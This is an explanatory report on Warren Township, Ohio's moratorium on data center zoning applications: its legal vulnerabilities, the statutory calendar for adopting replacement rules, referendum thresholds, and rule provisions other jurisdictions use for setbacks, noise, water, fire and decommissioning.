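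#### The case against the freeze

A developer would first point out that the legislature listed what townships may regulate and did not include the power to stop accepting applications. If trustees have only the powers a statute gives them, the developer would argue, a court should not add one for convenience.

The developer's better argument is about procedure. Chapter 519 requires public hearings and a recommendation from the zoning commission before township trustees vote to change zoning rules. For six months, a moratorium has the same effect as a rule that prohibits data centers. If trustees can impose one with a single vote at a regular meeting, the hearings protect no one. This argument is attractive because a judge could accept it without deciding that townships may never impose a moratorium. *Fairmount* did not help Bristolville, but it would be much more useful here, since the city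 in that case lost because its council had skipped the established process for a zoning change.

Parker said in August that the commission would put a moratorium "on the zoning books," which suggests a text amendment. The Tribune Chronicle's account of the November meeting mentions only the trustees' vote. If the township did adopt the moratorium as a text amendment, with the commission's recommendation and hearings by both boards, the procedural objection would fail.

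#### The case for the freeze

The township would reply that section 519.02 lets it regulate the use of land for trade and industry, and that a short pause on one use is a mild form of regulation. A township that may set conditions on data centers must be able to keep things as they are while it writes them. Otherwise developers would file as soon as they heard it was drafting rules, and under *Gibson* the rules would not apply to them. This argument is stronger in Ohio, where rights vest early, than in a state where rights vest only once the owner starts building.

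The township could also use the reasoning of the Lordstown decision, which does not appear to depend on home rule. The justices asked whether the developer had a vested right, and the same vesting rule applies to township certificates and village permits. A developer who now approaches Warren Township with a preliminary plan, or with nothing filed, has no more of a vested right than Bristolville had.

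Other townships have acted on the same view of their powers. Athens Township (2026), in southeast Ohio, cited section 519.02 and the attorney general's 2003 opinion in its resolution to stop receiving, processing or approving applications for data center zoning certificates. In Ashland County, Montgomery Township's trustees unanimously approved a two-year moratorium. Ashland Source reported that a trustee, John Keim, drafted it with help from the first assistant county prosecutor, Michael Donatini, after first proposing an outright ban. County prosecutors usually serve as legal advisers to Ohio townships, so at least one prosecutor's office evidently considered a freeze four times as long as Warren Township's defensible.

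Practice of this kind shows what local lawyers think they can defend, but neither it nor an attorney general's opinion binds a court, and officials do not all agree. Tony Vero, a Richland County commissioner, told residents in May that the commissioners could not put a data center moratorium on the whole county because they "are not a legislative body," according to Richland Source's *Richland County commissioners oppose data center plan but cannot ban them* (2026). Counties, like townships, get their zoning powers from statute, yet Warren County's commissioners imposed their pause. The difference may be that Warren County's pause covers only townships without home rule where the county controls zoning, as WCPO reported, while Vero was speaking about an entire county. Richland Source stated that townships, cities and villages can block such projects under Ohio law.

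#### Where this leaves Warren Township

The Lordstown decision very likely protects Warren Township against vested rights claims too, but it does little to show that the trustees had the power to adopt the moratorium the way they did. A court would probably be sympathetic to a six-month pause while rules are being drafted and no applicant is waiting, but less so if the trustees kept renewing it without producing any rules. The procedural objection is a real risk in either case.

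If a court did accept that objection and find the moratorium void, it would treat the inspector's refusal as unlawful. Under *Gibson*, the developer could then claim review under the code in force on the day it filed, which had no data center rules, even if the trustees had adopted strict ones before the judgment. A developer who doubted the moratorium's validity would thus have a reason to file a complete application during the freeze, get a written denial and appeal.

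Nobody has filed an application. To do so, a developer would need the owner's consent and a plan detailed enough to count as an application, and the steel site is still in foreclosure. The township's most reliable protection is to adopt its rules before anyone files, because then it would not matter whether the moratorium had been lawful.

### The federal limit on temporary freezes

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution sets a separate limit. It requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use, and courts can treat a regulation that goes too far as a taking. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that a rule is generally a taking, without further inquiry, if it permanently deprives land of all economic value. Landowners then argued that a temporary freeze has the same effect while it lasts.

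The court rejected that argument in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The justices held, by six votes to three, that a moratorium is not automatically a taking. Courts must consider each one's circumstances, including its economic effect on the owner, how far it upsets expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested, and the character of the government's action. The majority reasoned that planners need time and that having to pay for every pause would push them into hasty decisions. It also suggested that courts should view a moratorium longer than a year with special skepticism, but declined to make a year the limit.

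A claim against Warren Township would be weak by this standard. Its freeze lasts less than a fifth as long as the one at Lake Tahoe and stops only one use of land. The owner of the steel site may still sell it or apply to put a factory or warehouse there. No one has announced a data center investment that the pause would disrupt, and the contamination and foreclosure reduce the site's value far more than six months without data center applications.

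Developers who lose zoning disputes in Ohio bring federal claims, often several at once. In *Lifestyle Communities v. City of Worthington*, the city refused a developer's rezoning request, and the developer sued, alleging a taking and violations of due process, equal protection and free speech, among other claims. The trial court dismissed all but the takings claim and the request for a declaratory judgment, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Lifestyle Communities, Ltd. v. City of Worthington, Ohio* (2026). A moratorium can also violate a federal statute. Steubenville, Ohio's moratorium on new group housing for people with mental disabilities violated the Fair Housing Act, according to the attorney general's 2003 opinion. A data center company could not use that law, which protects people from discrimination in housing.

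Extending the freeze is the one easy way for the trustees to weaken their position under federal law. One six-month extension would bring Warren Township's moratorium to a year, in November 2027. A second would take it past a year, when the *Tahoe-Sierra* majority thought judges should become skeptical, and the trustees would need a good explanation for why the rules were still unfinished.

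## How the township turns a pause into rules

Whether the trustees need an extension depends on how fast the township can amend its zoning resolution. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 519.12 Zoning amendments* (2026) sets out the procedure, and its current version took effect on 23 September 2026. The procedure takes at least 60 days from the formal start to the day the new rules apply, and up to 150 if each board uses all the time it has. The moratorium lasts about 181 days, 13 of which will have passed when the zoning commission meets on 7 December. That leaves enough time for the procedure, but the commission has to finish a draft before the procedure can begin.

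### The steps of a text amendment

The zoning commission can start an amendment by passing a motion, and the trustees can start one by passing a resolution and sending it to the commission. An owner or tenant of affected property can also apply for one. In Warren Township the commission will probably start the amendment, since Parker's board was already working on wording in August.

The moratorium may conflict with an owner's right to apply for a zoning amendment. The statute requires the commission to set a hearing date when an owner applies, but Wilson described the pause as covering any zoning application related to data centers. If the owner of the steel site applied for an amendment to allow a data center, the township would have trouble using its own resolution to avoid a duty under state law. It would give up little by holding the hearing, because the trustees could still reject the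 amendment.

Within five days of the start, the zoning commission must send the proposal and its text to the county planning commission. The zoning commission therefore needs a draft by then, and a general instruction to write rules is probably not enough to start the five-day period. Pierce Township's trustees gave such an instruction on 18 November, when they directed their zoning commission to add a data center ban to the code, according to WVXU's *Data centers, nuclear power on their way to being banned in Pierce* (2026).

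The county planners recommend approving, rejecting or changing the draft. Their recommendation is not binding, as the news outlet The Reporting Project noted in covering St. Albans Township, east of Columbus. But the zoning commission has to consider it at its hearing, so the two boards need to coordinate their meetings. St. Albans Township's *Zoning Commission Hearing Minutes* (2026) record that the county planners voted on a data center amendment on 2 February, three days before the township's hearing. In St. Clair Township, both boards approved an amendment on the same day. The county planners there suggested that the text explain the township's reasons more explicitly, including its concerns about electricity, water and noise, WCPO reported. Trumbull County's planning commission will review the drafts from both Warren Township and Champion, so it should be able to catch differences between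 rules that are meant to match.

The zoning commission must hold its hearing 20 to 40 days after the amendment process starts. The Leroy Township Zoning Commission (2026), in northeast Ohio, scheduled a hearing 29 days ahead on amendments that included a definition of data centers. The commission must publish a notice at least ten days before the hearing, in a newspaper, on the state's public notice website, or on the township's own website and social media account. It must also make the draft available for inspection for at least ten days. Neighbors get letters only if the township is rezoning ten or fewer parcels. A text amendment requires no letters, so people living near the steel site would have to watch for the published notice.

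After the hearing, the commission has 30 days to send the trustees its recommendation. The trustees must hold their own hearing within 30 days of receiving it, again with ten days' notice, and vote within 20 days after that. They can adopt, reject or change the recommendation, and rejecting or changing it takes a majority, or two of the three trustees. Changing it could help Warren Township match Champion's rules late in the process.

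An amendment takes effect 30 days after the trustees adopt it unless residents petition for a referendum. The old code remains in force during those 30 days, so the moratorium has to last until the new rules take effect to keep a developer from filing under the old ones.

### The calendar to 24 May 2027

If the commission had a draft ready and started the amendment on 7 December, the statute would allow these dates:

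| Step | Time allowed | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning commission's hearing | 20 to 40 days after the start | 27 December | 16 January |
| Commission's recommendation | Up to 30 days after its hearing | 27 December | 15 February |
| Trustees' hearing | Up to 30 days after they receive the recommendation, with 10 days' notice | 6 January | 17 March |
| Trustees' vote | Up to 20 days after their hearing | 6 January | 6 April |
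| Rules take effect | 30 days after the vote | 5 February | 6 May |

Even at the slowest pace the statute permits, the rules would take effect 18 days before the moratorium ends on about 24 May. At that pace, the commission would have to start by 25 December for the rules to take effect in time. At the fastest pace, it could start as late as 25 March. Both extremes are unlikely, since few boards would hold a hearing on the Sunday after Christmas or use every day the statute allows.

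The trustees' meeting schedule is a tighter constraint. For rules to take effect by 24 May, the trustees must adopt them by 24 April. They meet on the last Tuesday of the month, so their last regular meeting before that deadline is on 30 March. Rules adopted at the next meeting, on 27 April, would take effect on 27 May, three days after the moratorium expires. The 27 April meeting is also the last regular meeting at which they can extend the moratorium, because the May meeting falls on the 25th. The trustees could avoid either problem by calling a special meeting in time.

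A more realistic calendar follows the monthly meetings. The table below assumes that the zoning commission meets on the first Monday of each month, as it will in December, and that it starts the amendment at one meeting, then holds its hearing and makes its recommendation at the next. It also assumes that the trustees hold their hearing and vote at their next regular meeting.

| Commission starts the amendment | Rules take effect, on monthly meetings | Rules take effect, at the slowest pace |
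|---|---|---|
| 7 December | 25 February | 6 May |
| 4 January | 25 March | 3 June |
| 1 February | 29 April | 1 July |
| 1 March | 27 May | 29 July |

With monthly meetings, the commission has until 1 February, eight weeks after the December meeting, to finish its draft, but only if neither board postpones a vote.

### Drafting time and legal review

The statute sets no deadline for writing the draft, and other townships have fallen behind at this stage. Weathersfield Township, also in Trumbull County, had its zoning commission, law director and zoning inspector working on rules but still needed six more months, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center rules not yet ready* (2026). At a township meeting covered by Scioto Post, a trustee named Wolfe argued that six months would be enough to update the zoning code. Other trustees doubted that they could write legally airtight rules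 that quickly, and the board chose twelve months.

Warren Township could use the county's data center zoning text as a starting point. In June, Jeff Tucker, a trustee in nearby Braceville Township, said the county planning commission was working on that text, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Braceville enacts 6 month moratorium on data centers* (2026). Using it would save drafting time and probably make the county's review easier. It is unclear how much the township's own commission has drafted since August, because Parker described the December meeting only as a discussion.

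Legal review could take up much of the remaining time. Jeff Stitt, chairman of Pierce Township's zoning commission, said the commission would probably hire a consultant next to help make sure its rules hold up legally. Pierce's moratorium runs to the end of May, so its commission has nearly the same deadline as Warren Township's. Trumbull County's planning commission declined to recommend an outright ban in Hubbard Township until the township's lawyer had considered whether it was legal, according to The Vindicator's *Hubbard Township places moratorium on data centers* (2026). Warren Township should allow more time for legal review the stricter it wants its rules to be.

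If the commission spent 60 days after 7 December drafting the rules and then waited 30 days for a lawyer's opinion, it would start the amendment on 7 March. At the fastest pace the rules would take effect on 6 May, but that would probably require special meetings. On the regular monthly schedule the moratorium would expire before the rules took effect, and at the slowest pace they would not take effect until 4 August.

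The township can save most of that month by having the lawyer review the draft while the amendment is under way. St. Albans Township did something similar. The county planners approved its amendment on the condition that the township consider comments from their staff and the county prosecutor's office. The zoning commission can recommend a modified version after its hearing without restarting the process. A developer might object if the final rules differed greatly from the published draft, so late changes are better suited to fixing definitions than to turning limits into a ban.

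### A referendum petition

Residents who oppose an amendment have 30 days after the trustees adopt it to file a petition for a referendum. The petition needs signatures equal to at least 35% of all votes cast for governor in the township's zoned area at the latest election for that office. The totals from the 3 November 2026 election will apply, since the Trumbull County Board of Elections scheduled their certification for 19 November.

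If 2,000 people in the township voted for governor, a petition would need 700 valid signatures, or more than 23 a day. Before October 2023 it would have needed 160. Brooks (2025) explained in *Am. Sub. HB 96*, a letter from the Ohio Township Association to legislators, that a compromise in the previous state budget had raised the threshold from 8% to 15%. The association opposed a further increase to 35%, arguing that no one had shown 15% to be inadequate. The legislature adopted the increase anyway (Ohio Legislative Service Commission, *H.B. 96 Final Analysis*).

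Residents of townships where the county controls zoning face a much lower threshold, which is still 8% for most amendments under the existing law reprinted in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 985*. WYSU's *Getting local issues before voters in Ohio would be easier under bill* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Ty Mathews, wants to lower the 35% requirement to 20%, partly because of data centers. In the example above, 20% would be 400 signatures. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026, and in early September the Ohio House's *House Bill 985* page showed that it had not yet reached a committee.

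Petitioners also need the current form. The previous version of section 519.12 of the Ohio Revised Code required 35% in its text but printed 15% in its sample petition. The legislature corrected the form in September 2026, and using the old one would give opponents a reason to challenge the petition.

A successful petition would delay the rules by months. The amendment cannot take effect until voters approve it at the next primary or general election held at least 90 days after the petition is filed. The deadline for the 4 May 2027 primary is 3 February (Franklin County Board of Elections, *2027 Primary Schedule*, 2026). On the monthly calendar, the trustees could not adopt rules before 26 January, leaving eight days for residents to collect the signatures and for the trustees to forward them. The vote would therefore almost certainly be at the general election on 2 November (Franklin County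 Board of Elections, *2027 General Schedule*, 2026).

By then the moratorium would have been over for more than five months, unless the trustees had extended it. One six-month extension would last until about 24 November 2027. Voter-approved rules take effect when the elections board certifies the result. If certification took as long as the board planned for in 2026, the rules would take effect on 18 November, six days before the extension ended. If voters rejected the rules, the township would have to start again and extend the moratorium beyond a year.

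Voters can only approve or reject the rules the trustees adopted. If residents who want a ban defeat milder rules, they would be left with the old code, which apparently has no rules written for data centers. A petition makes more sense for people who want fewer restrictions, but the 35% signature requirement makes one unlikely unless the rules badly divide the township.

Residents have no right to a referendum on a zoning amendment for property involved in a "megaproject," a category of very large investments defined in a state tax-credit law, and such an amendment takes effect immediately. This would apply if a data center on the steel site qualified as a megaproject and the trustees rezoned the land for it.

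### Liberty Township's permanent change

Liberty Township, in Butler County, changed its zoning in the summer of 2026 without first adopting a moratorium. Under the old rules, a developer could build a data center with permission from the board of zoning appeals, or in some cases without any approval, according to WVXU's *Liberty Township residents will get to weigh in on future data centers*. The amendment sends every data center proposal through the township's planned unit development process. The trustees hold a public hearing on each project and then vote on it, and they can attach conditions.

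The zoning commission recommended the change on 15 June, and Stephen Knobel of WCPO reported that the trustees expected to hold a hearing on 7 July and might decide that night. They adopted it 3-0 on 21 July, and it took effect on 21 August. The last part of the process, from recommendation to effect, therefore took 67 days, against a statutory maximum of 80. At the same pace, Warren Township's zoning commission would have to make its recommendation by 18 March. (Liberty's rules took effect 31 days after the vote, so a cautious township should allow an extra day.)

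Todd Minniear, president of Liberty's trustees, knew of no data center proposal there, but companies were building data centers elsewhere in the county. He told WVXU that the trustees preferred a permanent change because moratoriums expire, and they doubted that the issues around data centers would be "clearly solved over the next 12 months." They were more comfortable requiring each project to come before them, and so before the public. Minniear wanted answers about energy costs, water and noise before voting for any project.

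A comparison with surrounding Butler County supports his point about expiry. The day after Liberty's zoning commission made its recommendation, the county's commissioners imposed a six-month moratorium on the six townships where they control zoning. WVXU reported that the moratorium took effect immediately, so it would expire in mid-December, while Liberty's requirement has no end date.

Liberty took a risk that Warren Township has tried to avoid. It had no freeze until 21 August, so a developer who filed a complete permit application before then could have argued under *Gibson* that the old rules applied. Liberty's approach also leaves a lot to the judgment of the trustees in office. Minniear called approval "a long shot," but later trustees could be more welcoming, and a developer has little way of knowing in advance what they would accept.

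Warren Township could use both methods. Molly Bryden, a researcher at the progressive think tank Policy Matters Ohio, told WVXU that local lawmakers can make a change like Liberty's while a moratorium is in place. A short amendment requiring the trustees' approval for every data center would take less time to draft than detailed limits on noise or distance, and the commission could add those limits later. If the township's code has no planned unit development process, the commission would have to write one, which would use up much of the time saved.

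## What data center zoning rules contain

Warren Township's zoning commission has several existing texts to borrow from. Champion's board is already reading texts from Hubbard Township and the county planning commission. The most detailed local text is *Data Centers* (2026), a 13-page draft from the Village of McDonald, where Oppidan looked at former U.S. Steel land. Its markup replaces a reference to DCNR, Pennsylvania's conservation department, with Ohio's equivalent, so the village probably adapted a Pennsylvania model. McDonald has home rule, so a township copying the draft would need to check each provision against its own narrower powers.

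Hubbard Township's *Public Hearing Notice* (2026) for 26 January proposed to prohibit data centers. The township later announced a 15 September hearing on a new article of rules for them instead, and its *News Archive* (2026) lists another hearing on 28 October. The Hubbard figures below come from what trustee Eric Lamb told residents in July, and the October version of the rules may differ.

### Which buildings count as data centers

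The way a zoning code defines a data center determines which of its rules apply. *Data Centers in the LUC Region* (Bell, 2026), a guide for three counties in west-central Ohio, gives the example of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The county at first classified them as offices, so developers could build them in office zones without special approval.

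Most definitions depend on a building's main purpose. McDonald's definition covers a facility "used primarily for" storing, managing, processing and transmitting digital data. It excludes a hospital's server room because the hospital's main purpose is treating patients. It does cover a bank's separate computer building, although Freeman, the Pierce Township trustee, named banks' data centers among those worth keeping.

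One solution is a separate class for data centers that serve a single organization. Williamstown Township (2026), in Michigan, drafted a rule that would require site plan approval for data centers in this class that draw less than 150 kilowatts. Such a class needs a size limit, because a hyperscale campus can also serve a single company.

Hubbard's trustees used a much broader definition in November, when they required township officials to report any developer's request for a nondisclosure agreement. According to The Vindicator's *Hubbard trustees pass resolution against data center NDAs* (2026), the resolution covers server farms, cryptocurrency mines, AI computing facilities, anything else built mainly to house computer equipment, and any facility that would use 5 megawatts or more at peak. That breadth does little harm in a disclosure rule, but in a zoning code it would subject a new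 electric arc furnace to data center rules.

A definition can also be too narrow. Dublin, Ohio, defines a data center as focused on "the mass storage of data," which poorly describes a campus that trains AI models, where the main activity is computation. Bell recommends a clear, fairly general definition, with the technical requirements in separate standards.

The commission also has to decide which equipment counts as part of the data center. McDonald's draft treats backup generators, substations and cooling towers as accessory uses if they are on the same site. It excludes power plants that would supply the data center in normal operation, so a developer that wanted to install its own gas turbines for that purpose would need to get permission on some other basis.

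### Megawatts or floor area

A size threshold can exempt small data centers or apply stricter rules to large ones. A threshold based on floor area is easy to administer because the zoning inspector can read the area off the plans. Power is a better guide to a data center's effects, since it determines how much heat the cooling equipment must remove, but the inspector has to rely on the developer or the utility for the figure.

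The two measures can diverge a lot. Crane, the company behind the Pierce Township proposal, planned three buildings of 200,000 to 300,000 square feet each for its 300 megawatts, according to WCPO. That is 333 to 500 watts per square foot. At the same density, a 15,000-square-foot data center would draw 5 to 7.5 megawatts, and a 50,000-square-foot one 17 to 25.

Rush County (2026), in Indiana, puts a data center in its smallest class if it has less than 50,000 square feet "and/or" less than 5 megawatts. A developer could argue that a 40,000-square-foot building drawing 15 megawatts qualifies on floor area alone. Requiring a project to stay under both limits would prevent this. A township should also count all the buildings on a site together, or a developer could divide a campus into pieces that each fall below the threshold.

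The trustees of Shalersville Township, in Portage County, limited the power of data centers in the light industrial area to less than 25 megawatts after hearing that their earlier wording was unclear, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Shalersville Twp. sets new zoning limits for data center development*. The developers' lawyer, Liz Alexander, called the change unlawful and said it did not affect a conditional use application already on file. *Gibson* appears to support the second point.

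In Pierce Township, Freeman's original motion would have prohibited data centers of 250 megawatts or more. Freeman removed the threshold during the meeting, so the ban would also cover hospitals' and banks' data centers unless the zoning commission exempts them. Under the original threshold, Crane could have avoided the ban by reducing its project to 249 megawatts.

### Districts and types of approval

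In northwest Ohio, Swancreek Township's May draft of its zoning rules allowed data centers of up to 15,000 square feet in the M1 manufacturing district and assigned larger ones to M2 (Davis, 2026, *Zoning Commission Drafts Rules For Data Center Development*). Saginaw Township, Michigan, confined medium and hyperscale data centers to a narrow section of the township (Michigan Public, *Data center restrictions pass in Saginaw Township and Romulus*).

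Keeping data centers out of residential and farming districts most directly addresses the first item on Anthony's list. Another reason to do so, according to Bell, is that a data center on undeveloped land can bring a new water line, and other unplanned development may follow along it. In Warren Township, limiting data centers to industrial land would steer developers toward the steel site.

The code must then say what kind of approval a data center needs in those districts.

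- **Permitted use.** The zoning inspector issues a permit if the project meets the written requirements.
- **Conditional use.** The board of zoning appeals reviews each project and can attach conditions.
- **Planned unit development.** The trustees hold a hearing and vote on each project, as in Liberty Township.
- **Prohibited use.** Nobody can approve a data center without changing the code or granting a variance.

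Classifying data centers as a permitted use gives developers the most predictability and residents the least say. In Hubbard, a developer was interested in heavy industrial land where "pretty much anything's a go," according to trustee Jason Tedrow. Jerome Township allowed data centers as a permitted use, but after living with two Amazon data centers, one of its trustees wanted to make them a conditional use, according to WVXU's *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months* (2025).

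Conditional review suits Anthony's call for adequate infrastructure because officials would struggle to judge adequacy before seeing a project. The board considers whether roads, fire protection, water and sewers can serve the site, and whether the project would impose excessive public costs. It must still apply the standards in the code. If those require little more than that a project be "harmonious" with its surroundings, a developer who is denied approval could dispute much of the decision in court.

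A township can add public notice and meeting requirements to any of these routes. Saginaw requires developers to notify residents within half a mile and hold at least two community meetings.

### Setbacks and height

A setback is the minimum distance between a building and a property line or other boundary. Saginaw requires 500 feet between data center buildings or equipment and residential property. McDonald's draft requires 400 feet from a property line beside a residential district and 100 feet from most others, with an exception for lines in the Mahoning River. Swancreek proposed 150 feet from homes and residential districts. A draft in the minutes of Greenfield Township (2026) calls for 1,000 feet.

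A square site of 360 acres, about the area of the steel property, measures 3,960 feet on a side. A 500-foot setback on every edge takes 1,000 feet off both the length and the width and leaves a square of 2,960 feet, or about 201 acres. The other distances work the same way:

| Setback on every edge | Land left for building | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 325 acres | 90% |
| 150 feet | 308 acres | 85% |
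| 400 feet | 229 acres | 64% |
| 500 feet | 201 acres | 56% |
| 1,000 feet | 88 acres | 24% |

These are worst cases, because most of the rules require the long setback only beside homes. With homes along one edge and no setback elsewhere, the 500-foot rule would leave 315 acres. Even the 1,000-foot setback wouldn't exclude a hyperscale data center from a site this large. Crane's three buildings would cover only 14 to 21 acres if they were all one story high, though substations, generators and roads would need additional land.

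Small sites lose a much larger share of their land to setbacks. The developer who approached Hubbard wanted to build 100 to 300 megawatts on 75 acres. If that site were square, a 500-foot setback on every edge would leave 15 acres to build on, a fifth of the land. Long setbacks therefore favor the largest properties, which can hold the largest data centers.

Height limits also vary widely. McDonald's draft allows 50 feet in one industrial district and 70 in the other. Hubbard's draft allowed 25 feet and barred developers from digging down to gain height, as Lamb said in The Vindicator's *Hubbard officials discuss potential data center* (2026). Those restrictions would rule out three-story buildings like those planned for Lordstown. A low limit also spreads the same floor area over more ground, which may mean more paving and less room for trees.

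McDonald would require a planted strip inside the setback, 100 to 300 feet deep along streets and near homes, depending on the size of the buildings. Within three years, the plants would have to screen the site to a height of 12 feet above any earth bank. Ohio law lets townships set landscaping standards but not regulate exterior building materials, so Warren Township might not be able to adopt McDonald's requirement for subdued, low-reflective materials.

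### Noise

Saginaw's limit is 40 decibels at the property line, roughly the level of a quiet library. Hubbard's draft set a limit of 42. The Vindicator reported that Phil Pegg, a trustee in Vienna Township, also in Trumbull County, asked for a limit of 85 decibels. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so each 10-decibel increase means ten times the sound energy and sounds about twice as loud to most people.

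Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A cooling unit that produced 70 decibels at 50 feet would produce 64 at 100 feet and 40 at 1,600 feet. To meet Saginaw's limit by distance alone, the unit would have to be at least 1,600 feet from every property line. On the square 360-acre site, only the middle 13 acres are that far away.

| Limit at the property line | Distance needed for this one unit |
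|---|---|
| Vienna proposal, 85 decibels | Under 10 feet |
| Greenfield draft, 70 decibels | 50 feet |
| Swancreek draft, 60 decibels | About 160 feet |
| Rush County at night, 45 decibels | About 900 feet |
| Hubbard draft, 42 decibels | About 1,250 feet |
| Saginaw, 40 decibels | About 1,600 feet |

A large data center has hundreds of fans. A hundred equal units close together are 20 decibels louder than one, so the group would produce 60 decibels at 1,600 feet and would not fall to 40 until about three miles away. To meet a limit of 40, the developer would have to buy quieter machines, enclose them or build barriers. A strict limit can therefore work without prohibiting data centers, but a limit of 40 costs a developer far more to meet than a limit of 60.

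The 6-decibel rule applies when the source is small compared with its distance from the listener. Near a long row of fans, the level falls by only about 3 decibels per doubling of distance, because a person moving away from one fan is still close to the rest of the row. For a row 900 feet long, the faster decline begins a few hundred feet away, which may be as far as the nearest house.

Air, walls and windows block less low-frequency hum than higher-pitched sound, so hum makes up more of what people hear at a distance or indoors. Most noise limits use A-weighting, a filter that imitates human hearing by discounting low frequencies. Electrical transformers in the United States hum at 120 hertz, where the filter takes off about 16 decibels, so a meter could read 40 decibels when the actual level of the hum is 56.

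Jerome Township residents complained of a persistent "industrial buzz," and the trustee who wanted stricter rules conceded that the noise might comply with the limits as officials measure it. Marana, Arizona, adds 5 decibels to a test result if the sound contains an audible continuous tone (Cree, *Marana tightens data center rules*). McDonald's draft calls for C-weighted measurements, which keep most of the low frequencies, and for separate readings in different frequency bands. It requires results to stay within "prescribed levels" but does not prescribe any, so Warren Township would have to set the limits itself if it copied this provision.

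McDonald's main noise limit is 50 decibels at the boundary of a property with a home, school or similar use, averaged over 24 hours after adding 5 decibels to evening sound and 10 to night sound. For a data center that hums steadily day and night, these additions raise the average by 6.7 decibels, so the effective limit is about 43 decibels, close to Hubbard's.

McDonald requires an acoustic study with the permit application and another before the building opens. *Data Center Zoning Ordinance*, a draft that offers local governments alternative provisions, adds a measurement of existing noise at the site boundary. Without that measurement, an inspector may be unable to show how much of the sound comes from the data center. The steel site is beside two state highways, and traffic alone may well exceed 40 decibels there for much of the day.

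Ohio townships may not be able to enforce a decibel limit. Bell lists noise among the possible standards but notes that Ohio's counties and townships "have limited authority to regulate" it. Hubbard and Swancreek drafted limits anyway. Setbacks and rules on where equipment may stand are legally safer, because state law expressly lets townships regulate the location of structures. They would still give neighbors some protection if a court struck down the decibel limit.

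### Generators, lighting, water and traffic

Backup generators usually burn diesel and run during outages and tests. Rush County allows testing only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., after 48 hours' notice to adjacent owners. Swancreek proposed enclosed, sound-dampened generators. The commission should make sure its acoustic study includes generators. *Data Center Zoning Ordinance* leaves backup equipment out of the combined noise estimate, so a project that passes based on that estimate could still be loud on test days.

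Some officials want data centers to generate their own power all the time. Pegg proposed that any data center in Vienna using more than 5 megawatts generate the excess on or beside its site. The aim is to protect other customers, but neighbors would live near a power plant as well as a data center.

Lighting is easier to regulate because an inspector can measure it and the fixtures are ordinary. McDonald's draft limits light reaching a home to 0.1 footcandle, about ten times the light of a full moon. It requires shielded, downward-facing lamps in parking areas and on roads, and reduced lighting after hours. Hubbard's draft required compliance with dark-sky standards.

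Saginaw requires a closed-loop or recycled water system for cooling, which reuses water instead of continually drawing more. McDonald generally requires connection to public water and sewers, and the utility must confirm before the building opens that it has enough capacity. Solon Township's *Zoning Ordinance Amendment regarding Data Centers* (2026), a Michigan draft, calls for evidence of contact with the electricity supplier earlier, at the site plan stage.

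Water-use figures should cover the hottest days as well as the average. The city of Marysville, Ohio, estimated that a typical data center would use about 45,000 gallons of water a day on average but 630,000 at its peak. Bell also warns that air cooling, which saves water, uses more electricity and can be louder, so a strict water rule can make the noise limit harder to meet. Other authorities make most decisions about electricity prices and water permits.

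Data center rules cover traffic more briefly than the other items on Anthony's list, probably because few people work in a data center once it is built. Swancreek would require a traffic study for buildings larger than 50,000 square feet. McDonald asks for the number, timing and type of vehicle trips, and for enough room at the security gate to keep waiting vehicles off the road. Construction brings far more trucks, and a township could ask for a separate estimate of that traffic.

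### Fire protection and removal

A fire in April 2025 reportedly occupied firefighters in Jerome Township for more than 30 hours. A fire that long would be a heavy burden for Warren Township. At the November meeting where the trustees adopted the moratorium, Fire Chief Joseph Natali reported 73% coverage for October, which had depended on help from off-duty staff, and said other departments had helped with medical calls 32 times, according to the Tribune Chronicle.

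McDonald's draft requires equipment housings that can resist an internal electrical fire for at least 30 minutes, and fire suppression systems designed for batteries wherever a site stores power. Developers must also ensure that emergency radios work inside the buildings. The draft encourages a pond or water tower with its own hydrants. It does not require the developer to pay for firefighters or training, so a township with a small department would need to address that separately.

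Removal rules cover what happens when a data center closes. McDonald would require a plan for dismantling the equipment and a bond or similar guarantee worth 110% of the estimated cost, less the salvage value. The village could review the estimate every five years. Subtracting the salvage value is risky because a failing operator might sell the valuable equipment first and leave the rest. Marana includes a 15% contingency and requires developers to show at the start of the application process that they can cover the cost.

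Warren Township has more reason than most to want a guarantee, because the steel mill's owner left lagoons of contaminated water beside the river.

### Whether a township can prohibit data centers

Several Ohio townships are trying to ban data centers. Leroy Township (2026) proposed adding "Data Centers" to its list of prohibited uses. WCPO reported that St. Clair's amendment still needed the trustees' approval after the zoning commission voted on 10 November. Pierce's trustees decided on a ban after less than three months of study, although their moratorium had more than six months left. Freeman said the evidence had shown the township was not right for this type of data center.

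Lawyers and officials elsewhere doubt that a total ban would survive a court challenge. Fulton County Prosecutor Luke Jones advised Swancreek against fully prohibiting any type of business. "That invites a lot of constitutional litigation," Jones said, and the township could lose after paying for it. Justin Watson, chairman of Swancreek's zoning commission, concluded that "there has to be a legal pathway," Davis reported in *Commission Sends Data Center, Solar Field Rules To Swancreek Trustees*. Tedrow said Hubbard Township cannot ban data centers.

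Michigan bars local governments from totally excluding a lawful land use if suitable land exists and there is a "demonstrated need" for it, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). After Saline Township refused to rezone farmland for a data center, the developer sued under that rule, and the township settled and let the project go ahead. Ohio's township zoning law has no equivalent provision, and no Ohio court appears to have ruled on a township's permanent data center ban.

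An Ohio developer would instead argue that the power to regulate land uses does not include the power to abolish one, and that a total ban is arbitrary. The developer would start at a disadvantage on the second point because the Ohio Supreme Court held in *Goldberg Companies v. Richmond Heights* (1998) that zoning rules are presumed constitutional unless a challenger shows that they are clearly arbitrary and unreasonable and have no substantial relation to public health, safety, morals or general welfare.

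The township's reasons therefore matter a great deal. County planners advised St. Clair to state its reasons in the amendment, and the planners reviewing the amendment in St. Albans Township (2026) asked for a public record of why the township was removing uses from its code. Popular opposition is weaker support for an amendment. John Glenn, a St. Clair commissioner, said that the majority did not want a data center and that the commission's job was to help take care of citizens. A developer's lawyer would quote his remark about the majority to argue that the commission acted on popular opposition.

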